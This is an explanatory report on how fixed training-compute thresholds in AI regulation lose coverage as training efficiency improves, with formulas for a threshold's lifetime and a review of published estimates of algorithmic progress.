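# How fast fixed compute thresholds lose coverage as AI training becomes more efficient

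## What is a compute threshold, and how can it lose coverage?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which a law or policy applies to an AI model or its developer. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, in a United States executive order of October 2023 that is no longer in force. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold has extra duties, such as notifying the authorities and testing the model for dangerous abilities.

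The threshold in the law stays fixed while training methods improve. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability; *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3× to 60×. Coverage loss is the process by which training runs below the threshold eventually produce models with the abilities that lawmakers wanted to cover.

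### Counting the computation

The models that these rules cover have billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step as the model processes a large body of data. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP performed during its training. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely work at top speed during training.

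For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the 6 comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, and a detailed count that allows for very long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only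 those active parameters count. The rule also fits an example in the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives as 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

If a developer keeps a model's size secret, an outsider can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed achieved, which is typically 20% to 60% for language models. Erben and colleagues compared this method with the calculation based on model size for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold counts as above it.

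Most training compute usually goes to pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or problem solver, using methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. Inference is the use of the finished model. Barnett notes that a frontier model, one of the most advanced, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs) to train but only a few to run.

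Which of these stages count towards a threshold is partly a matter of choice. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that other models write. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the known relationships between compute and performance are for pretraining, fine-tuning adds little compute, and downstream developers fine-tune too often for anyone to keep a running total. A model trained with close to 10^25 FLOP could therefore be above the threshold under the recital's count and below it under Heim and Koessler's.

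Regulators chose training compute mainly because they can have the figure early, before anyone has tested what the model can do. Companies plan expensive runs in detail, so a developer can estimate the compute before training begins and knows it before release. Compute is also hard to hide, since the cloud companies that rent out the chips can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. It has also tracked capability. Erben and colleagues note that training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude over a decade, alongside large advances in what language models can do. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily dodge the measure, because less compute means a weaker model if the training method stays the same. They acknowledge that better methods weaken this link over time, and they class this as natural progress rather than evasion, though the effect for the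 regulator is much the same.

### One shift, two effects

If capability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, each training method gives a rising curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes algorithmic progress as a shift of this curve to the left, because a better method reaches the same capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, and multiplying a run's actual compute by it gives the effective compute. With a gain of 4, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP performs like an older run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered the older run but does not cover the new one. The term "algorithmic" is loose, because better training data also shifts the curve, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the shift.

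Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that the same capability takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys more capability. They measure investment in dollars, so cheaper chips contribute to these effects along with better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Only the part of such a drop that comes from better algorithms affects what a FLOP threshold covers.

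Both effects are readings of a single shift, and a simple model makes the connection exact. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, fits the equation

C = k · log F + b

where C is the capability score, F the training compute, k the gain from extra compute and b the quality of the method. If better methods raise b by some amount, every budget yields that much more capability. The compute needed for any fixed capability falls by a factor of e raised to the power (rise in b ÷ k). With k at 0.2, the value fitted to Meta's Llama 2 models, a rise of 0.3 in b cuts the requirement by about 4.5×. A smaller k makes the cut larger, because where extra compute buys little, a modest improvement in method replaces a great deal of it. The equation assumes that the curve moves left by the same distance everywhere. Epoch AI warns that it may not, and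 that the gain could differ between small and large budgets.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of actor whose spending stays constant: one that spends heavily to push the frontier, one with a moderate budget that builds models for its own products, and an individual or small research group with very little money. A model acquires "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which nobody can afford to reach at the start. As efficiency improves, the big spender reaches that level first, then the moderate spender, and eventually the individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the big spender's models far beyond X.

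Suppose these budgets are in FLOP, and a regulator sets a threshold between the big spender's and the moderate spender's. When X first appears, the threshold covers the only developer that has it. After one round of improvement, the moderate spender also has X, but no rule applies to it because it is below the threshold. The big spender is still above the threshold with an even better model, so a regulator who watches only the supervised companies would not notice the gap in coverage.

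Real developers depart from these assumptions in ways that change the timing. Large companies have raised their spending steeply, and they increasingly keep their best methods private, which slows everyone behind them. Some developers speed up access by publishing their models' parameters, which lets anyone with modest hardware have Capability X without training anything. This differs from coverage loss because the published model came from a run above the threshold, so its developer was under the rules when it decided to publish. A new run below the threshold does not bring its developer under the rules.

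### Two ways for a line to age

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Developers keep spending more and chips keep getting cheaper, so a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models comes to cover many that are no longer remarkable. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. In 2025 they recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, because the existing one would capture previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. In the same study, they list algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower it.

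Both kinds of ageing happen at once, and no single threshold fixes both. Raising the threshold exempts efficient new models that are as capable as the ones it used to cover. Lowering it brings in many older models that needed a lot of compute to reach modest capability. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator who lowers the threshold might need an extra condition, such as a cut-off by development date, to exclude the old models.

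How much each kind of ageing matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. In the AI Act, the 10^25 threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. By that standard, it may matter little if models with an ability that was striking in 2023 fall below the threshold once that ability is commonplace. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators to use the threshold to find the top 10 to 20 models, not to track a fixed level of ability over time.

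Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter regime, in which governments prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. This works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the limit are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous even after better models exist. They would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until at the extreme a single consumer graphics card was enough to train such a model.

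It may become less dangerous for other reasons, though. Heim and Koessler count society's ability to adapt, through stronger institutions and better defences, among the reasons to raise a threshold. People who agree on how fast compute requirements fall can still disagree about the right threshold if they expect different amounts of adaptation.

Over-inclusion takes up developers' and regulators' time, and regulators can see it in the number of notifications they receive. Coverage loss is harder to notice because developers below the threshold don't have to file anything. It is also different from gaps that existed from the start. For example, Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP never covered specialised models of that size, so their exclusion does not count as coverage loss.

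### Catch-up and frontier progress

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from other algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly other models reach a capability with less compute once some model has reached it. Release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough to measure it. In one of Scher's examples, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, using roughly a tenth of the training compute.

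Frontier progress is the increase in the best attainable capability that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on how good a model trained with an older method would have been with today's compute. Researchers estimate this by training a series of small models with the older method and extrapolating.

Training efficiency can improve at different speeds for developers at the frontier and those catching up. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Competitors also learn from a public success that the capability is achievable, and sometimes how to achieve it. Both speed up catch-up but do little for the leading company. On the other hand, extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make a better algorithm very valuable there.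 Scher is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks, as opposed to the narrower measure of how well a model predicts text.

Catch-up progress usually matters most for a fixed threshold. Lawmakers set a threshold with some level of capability in mind, often that of the strongest models at the time. The threshold loses coverage when later developers reach that level with compute below it, whether through a new architecture or by learning from an existing model (distillation). Scher therefore includes distilled models when measuring progress, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main estimate, which is about the relationship between compute and capability in frontier models.

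The rules for counting compute can narrow this gap a little. If a small model learns from a large one, a regulator could in principle add some of the large model's compute to the small one's total. Erben and colleagues would add only the compute used to run the large model, not to train it, and only where its output is specific to the model being trained. They would not count ordinary synthetic text, which any number of developers can reuse, although the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data among the things that should count.

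Frontier progress affects a threshold's coverage when lawmakers target a capability that no model has yet. If methods improve quickly while budgets stagnate, the first model with the dangerous capability may be trained with less compute than the threshold, leaving no earlier, larger run for the rule to cover.

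## How does a rate of progress translate into the lifetime of a threshold?

The lifetime of a threshold depends on how fast the compute needed for a capability falls, and on how far above the threshold the capability first appeared. Researchers usually express this rate as a yearly factor, r. If r is 10, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year takes 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. Published estimates of r range from about 2 to about 200.

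### Half-life and lifetime

Suppose the first model with some capability took F₀ FLOP to train. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it is

F(t) = F₀ ÷ r^t

The half-life is the time at which the requirement has dropped to half of F₀, which happens when r^t = 2. Solving for t and converting years to months gives

half-life in months = 12 · ln 2 ÷ ln r

For a threshold, let m be the first model's compute divided by the threshold. A developer can train the capability below the threshold once the requirement has fallen by a factor of m, so r^t = m and

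lifetime in years = ln m ÷ ln r

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Half-life (months) | Time to a tenfold fall (months) | Time to a hundredfold fall (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 40 | 80 |
| 3× | 7.6 | 25 | 50 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 12 | 24 |
| 20× | 2.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 60× | 2.0 | 7 | 13 |
| 200× | 1.6 | 5 | 10 |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold extends its lifetime by the same amount, which is 25 months if r is 3 and 7 months if r is 60. The differences between rows shrink towards the bottom of the table. Raising r from 2 to 3 shortens this extension by 15 months, while raising it from 60 to 200 shortens it by less than two months.

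In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher applies the lifetime formula to the two Qwen models. Their training compute differed by a factor of 11, so m is 11. With Scher's estimate of 57× a year, the formula gives 7.1 months, close to the actual gap of about 7.5 months. This is a fairly weak test, because Scher picked two models near the frontier of compute efficiency, and models like these set the trend.

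Some authors report a half-life instead of a yearly factor. To convert, raise 2 to the power (12 ÷ half-life in months). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found a half-life of 8.4 months for pretraining, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes r about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. They estimated separately how fast better methods reduce the parameters and the training data that a model needs. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the two yearly factors multiply, and the half-lives combine as

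compute half-life = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ parameter half-life + 1 ÷ data half-life)

If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8.

Percentages are easier to misread. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) converts a doubling of efficiency every 16 months into an improvement of about 68% a year. Since r is then 1.68, the compute needed falls by about 40% a year, not 68%.

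### A capability at 10^26 and a threshold at 10^25

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a developer releases the first model with some worrying capability on 1 January 2027, after a training run of exactly 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so m is 10.

If the requirement falls at a slow rate of 3× a year, it is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 at the start of 2029, and it drops below the threshold in early February 2029. At a middle rate of 10×, it reaches the threshold on 1 January 2028, and at a fast rate of 60×, in late July 2027. The European Commission has the power to amend the threshold, and would have roughly seven months to two years to do so before a developer could train the capability without crossing it.

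If the threshold were 10^26 instead, m would be 1 and the lifetime would be zero. The rule would cover the first model, but any improvement in efficiency would let the next developer stay below the threshold.

Capabilities that appear later start further above a fixed threshold, because training budgets keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest runs grows about 5× a year. If a threshold starts level with the largest runs, a capability that first appears two years later, in the largest model of its day, starts at 25 times the threshold (m = 25). The threshold then covers it for 35 months if r is 3, 17 months if r is 10 and 9 months if r is 60. However, the threshold also covers more models that lack the capability.

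### How low must a threshold be to last?

The same formula gives the safety margin. To last N years, a threshold must be r^N times lower than the compute the worrying capability would need with today's methods. For a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP today, the margins are as follows.

| r | Margin for two years | Threshold (FLOP) | Margin for five years | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
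| 2× | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 32 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 243 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 100 | 10^24 | 100,000 | 10^21 |
| 20× | 400 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.2 million | 3 × 10^19 |
| 60× | 3,600 | 3 × 10^22 | 780 million | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| 200× | 40,000 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 320 billion | 3 × 10^14 |

If training efficiency grows 2× or 3× a year, a regulator could plausibly set a threshold once and leave it for five years. At 20× a year, a threshold meant to last five years would have to be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 at top speed passes in 28 hours. A rule at that level would cover almost everyone who trains a model, so at fast rates, setting the threshold low in advance can't replace revising it regularly.

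Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten, although they intend it to cover future improvements in post-training, not algorithmic progress in general. If it were used for algorithmic progress in general, it would last about two years at 3× a year and one year at 10× a year.

Proposals for international agreements differ by far more than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give a compute limit above which training would be prohibited. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest limits corresponds to more than six years of progress if r is 3, and 20 months if r is 60.

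The figure of 10^24 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI that could destroy humanity. Its drafters deliberately chose a limit that some existing models already exceeded, because they expected later methods to get more capability out of each FLOP. If no model trained with up to 10^26 FLOP is dangerous in their sense, the margin is at least a factor of 100, which lasts about four years if training efficiency grows 3× a year, as they assume. They also propose restricting research into better training methods, which would reduce r.

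The same arithmetic applies to the clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100s at top speed would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After a year of 3× progress, they could reach the same capability in eight months. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to cut the limit to a third each year, which would bring it from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

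A regulator who often revises the threshold needs a margin that lasts only until the next revision. If r is 10, a margin of 3.2 covers six months and a margin of 1.5 covers two months. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly and that the threshold be lowered when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. That trigger gives early warning only while the efficient models are still above the threshold, where regulators can see them.

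The law could also lower the threshold automatically, by a factor of s each year. The lifetime is then ln m ÷ ln(r ÷ s). If the threshold falls 3× a year and the true rate of progress is 10× a year, a tenfold margin lasts 23 months instead of 12. If s is larger than r, the threshold always covers the capability but also covers weaker and weaker models. Because society can adapt, Heim and Koessler regard the speed of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

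### Why uncertain rates give lopsided dates

Estimates of r usually have ranges that are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Scher expects 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, a factor of five either way. The resulting range of lifetimes is not symmetric, because the lifetime formula has ln r in its denominator.

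For a capability that starts at ten times the threshold, Scher's central rate gives a lifetime of 9 months. The fast end of the interval gives 5 months and the slow end gives 40, so the threshold could fail 4 months sooner than the central estimate or last 31 months longer. Ho's range gives 12 months, with 7 at the fast end and 40 at the slow end. At slow rates, small changes in r greatly affect the lifetime. It would be 68 months at 1.5× a year, and with no progress (r = 1) the threshold would last indefinitely.

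An average lifetime is therefore misleading. If rates of 2×, 20× and 200× a year were equally likely, the average lifetime would be 18 months, twice the lifetime at the middle rate, because the threshold lasts so much longer at the slowest rate. A regulator who wants to be fairly sure of acting in time should plan for the short end of the range, which is also known more precisely than the long end. The fastest rates in Scher's and Ho's ranges differ by a factor of four, but the lifetimes they imply differ by only two months.

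To provide two years of cover, a threshold needs a margin of 4 at the slow end of Scher's range, 400 in the middle and 40,000 at the fast end. Choosing a margin in advance therefore involves much more uncertainty than deciding when to review the threshold.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats r as constant, but progress comes partly in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of average progress. If a similar advance arrived today, a tenfold margin would shrink to 1.4, and progress at their average rate would use that up in four months. The drafters of the treaty worry about such jumps because they may come with little warning, whereas steady progress at 3× a year would give plenty of warning that a threshold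 was about to fail.

A constant rate is also less reliable over long periods. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, but the largest gain in their data was less than half that size. They caution against inferring that very small models could match much larger ones. This matters particularly for the margin calculation. A tenfold fall has precedents, such as the Qwen models, but a margin of 100,000 assumes that the trend holds far beyond anything researchers have observed.

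The formula uses the same r for every capability and every amount of compute, although gains may differ between small and large budgets. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* shows that the estimated speed of progress in image recognition can vary by around a factor of ten, depending on whether researchers track an easy or a difficult level of accuracy. The formula also treats all FLOP as equal. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind, argues that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if only pretraining were improving. But some kinds of post-training add much more capability per FLOP than pretraining, so the right update depends on how developers divide their compute as well as on r.

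Another assumption is that the first model did not waste compute. Scher gives the example of xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the dataset to reach a certain score on a combined index of benchmarks. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band with an estimated tenth of the compute. A week of progress cannot explain that gap. If the first model used w times more compute than it needed, the true lifetime is ln(m ÷ w) ÷ ln r. In the worked example, a w of 10 would reduce the lifetime to zero, because a competent developer could have stayed below the threshold from the start. Wasteful first models also inflate r when researchers fit a trend through them.

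The formula gives the earliest date on which someone could train the capability below the threshold, but the actual date may be later. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers who know the best methods to spend efficiency gains on stronger models, so those developers have little reason to train the same capability with less compute. Smaller developers may need extra time to learn or rediscover the methods. How much extra time to allow depends on where r comes from. A rate like Scher's, based on released models, already includes much of this delay, while a rate based on laboratory comparisons of training methods does not.

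## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability been falling?

To estimate r, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of each model in a dataset. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability has no natural unit, so researchers have used whatever measure of capability lasted long enough to show a trend. They started with accuracy at labelling photographs and moved on to text prediction, combined benchmark scores and the length of the software tasks a model can finish.

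In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho sorts the ways of estimating this rate into two kinds. In the simpler kind, researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress. In the other kind, they fit an equation that links capability to compute and release date, then use it to calculate how much extra compute a year of better methods is worth. This lets them use data from many more models, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

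### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, drew such a line for image recognition. Their fixed level was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. For 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, trained later designs from public code and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched AlexNet:

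training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet, released in 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much compute for each pass. Over the whole period, the compute needed halved every 16 months, which makes r about 1.7.

The total of 44× depends on a few arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Over seven years, though, 30× and 44× are nearly the same yearly rate (1.6× and 1.7×). Hernandez and Brown also tested a higher accuracy target, 92.9%, and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months.

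Progress was faster in machine translation. The transformer matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4× a year. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI repeated a training run two months later with a fifth of the compute, but Hernandez and Brown put that case in a different category because a single team was redoing its own work.

Hernandez and Brown also suspected that 44× understates total algorithmic progress, because it counts only savings made after a capability first exists. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods might have taken enormous amounts of compute, and the figure leaves out that saving. The omission matters little for a threshold aimed at an existing capability, since only savings made after the first model can bring later models below the threshold.

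In a 2022 study of computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation and found that the compute needed for a given capability halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That makes r, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.

### Text prediction, 2012 to 2023

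Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models, and their half-life of 8.4 months has become the standard figure. They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text. They collected results on three standard sets of test text for over 400 models. For 231 of these models, they also had the release date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then kept at most three models per publication, which removed about 50 of the 231.

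Their starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it has read:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants.

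Next, they assume that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, by a factor that grows steadily over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(g·t)

effective data = D × e^(h·t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of progress. They put these effective amounts into the scaling law in place of N and D, and fit the result to the data to find g and h.

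For example, suppose that β is 0.2, and that the data term shrinks by 14% a year among models trained on the same amount of text. Doubling the text would shrink that term by 13%. A year of better methods therefore has slightly more effect than doubling the data, and the data needed for a given loss halves about every 11 months. The same calculation gives a half-life for parameters, and combining the two gives one for compute.

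Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the loss of the left-out models and gives the 8.4-month half-life, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar half-life, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. That would put r anywhere between 1.6 and about 250.

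The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives policymakers the narrower interval, an improvement in algorithmic efficiency of roughly 2× to 6× a year, based on this one study. Ho's 2026 review keeps the central estimate of 3× but uses updated data to recalculate the interval as 1.5× to 64×.

The study covers only pretraining. It excludes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and long reasoning before an answer, which have contributed much of the recent improvement in what models can do. It does include gains from better training data, because the equation does not separate the effects of cleaner text and better algorithms on how much a model learns from each token.

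### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Lawmakers care about what finished models can do, and benchmarks measure that more directly than loss does. But a single benchmark usually tracks progress for only a few years, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later ones all score near 100%.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and that

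score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. A weak model and a strong one need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests that they did take. Models with three or fewer scores were too poorly linked, so the team left them out.

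The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, for which the curve predicts a WinoGrande score of about 83%. GPT-5, from 2025, has a capability of 2.65. As a check, the team compared the models' capabilities with the length of the software tasks they can complete, and found a good match (an R² of 0.85).

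Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version of this score as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166 points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Training compute grew over the same period, so some of that rise comes from more compute and some from better methods.

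*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the effects of compute and method with the equation C = k · log F + b, where C is capability, F is compute, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. It first estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute alone. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

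With k fixed, each model's compute and capability give its b. Among models that advanced the frontier, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute is then

r = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to k. The first two generations of Llama give 5× and 4×, and the third gives 20×. The team is suspicious of the third figure but found no good reason to discard it. Across the three generations, with their confidence intervals, r could be anything from 1 to 50.

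The 6× describes models that were the most capable of their day, some of which used compute wastefully. When the team instead followed the models with the highest b, regardless of capability, it found a rate of 9×, with a range from 3× to 40×. This rate reflects the best that anyone could do with a given amount of compute, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know about developers below a threshold.

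The team also tried several alternatives:

- **A single regression.** Instead of taking k from the Llama models, they estimated k and the yearly rise in b together, from all the models at once. This gave 20× a year, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. Newer models tend to use more compute as well as better methods, so the regression has trouble dividing the credit between them.
- **A slope from models of all kinds.** They drew one line through capability and compute for every model with a compute estimate, ignoring differences in method. This gave a k of 0.22 and rates of 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for the most efficient ones. They expect these rates to be too low, because a line through models of different ages mistakes some of the benefit of better methods for a benefit of compute.
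- **Direct observation.** They drew lines through the most compute-efficient models within narrow bands of capability. Ten bands had enough models, and the rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

The directly observed rates show no steady trend across capability bands. The two bands with rates of 300× and 400× are slightly below GPT-4's capability, while the two highest bands both have a rate of 2×. The team considers this method unreliable and uses it only as a check.

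### The cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025

In December 2025, Scher relied mainly on direct observation, using training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten widely used benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. Scher then fitted a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate the yearly rate of decline in compute for that level.

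| Index score | Yearly fall in compute | Record-holding models | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | 9 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | 8 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 16× | 6 | 8 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | 8 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | 0 |

The median of these rates is 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted average of 57×, or roughly 60×, using logarithms to keep the largest rates from dominating. Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving none to levels with only two record-holders, all from August and September 2025.

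The 30,000× still has a large effect on that average. Without the 45-point level, the weighted mean would be about 25×. The median is the safer figure because it barely depends on any single level. It also changes fairly little when only the most reliable compute estimates are used, which give a median of 13× and a weighted mean of 47×.

Scher's scores come from finished models, with reasoning models set to their highest reasoning effort, but the compute estimates mostly cover only pretraining. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore appear to require no extra training compute. Scher thinks this changes the rates little, because post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of these models. It makes sense to include the benefit of post-training, since a developer below a threshold can use the same methods. However, the estimates also leave out the compute that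 a reasoning model uses for each answer.

Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, reached by weighing the results against earlier work rather than taking either headline figure at face value. Before the analysis, Scher had believed the rate was about 3×, the figure from Ho and colleagues.

### Working backwards from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

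Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. It follows that

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth from better methods)

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon grows for each 1% of extra compute. To find the last term, they need the other three.

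Whitfill and colleagues estimated e from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share training methods. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least that would have produced the same loss. This gives an e of about 0.45, which means that doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

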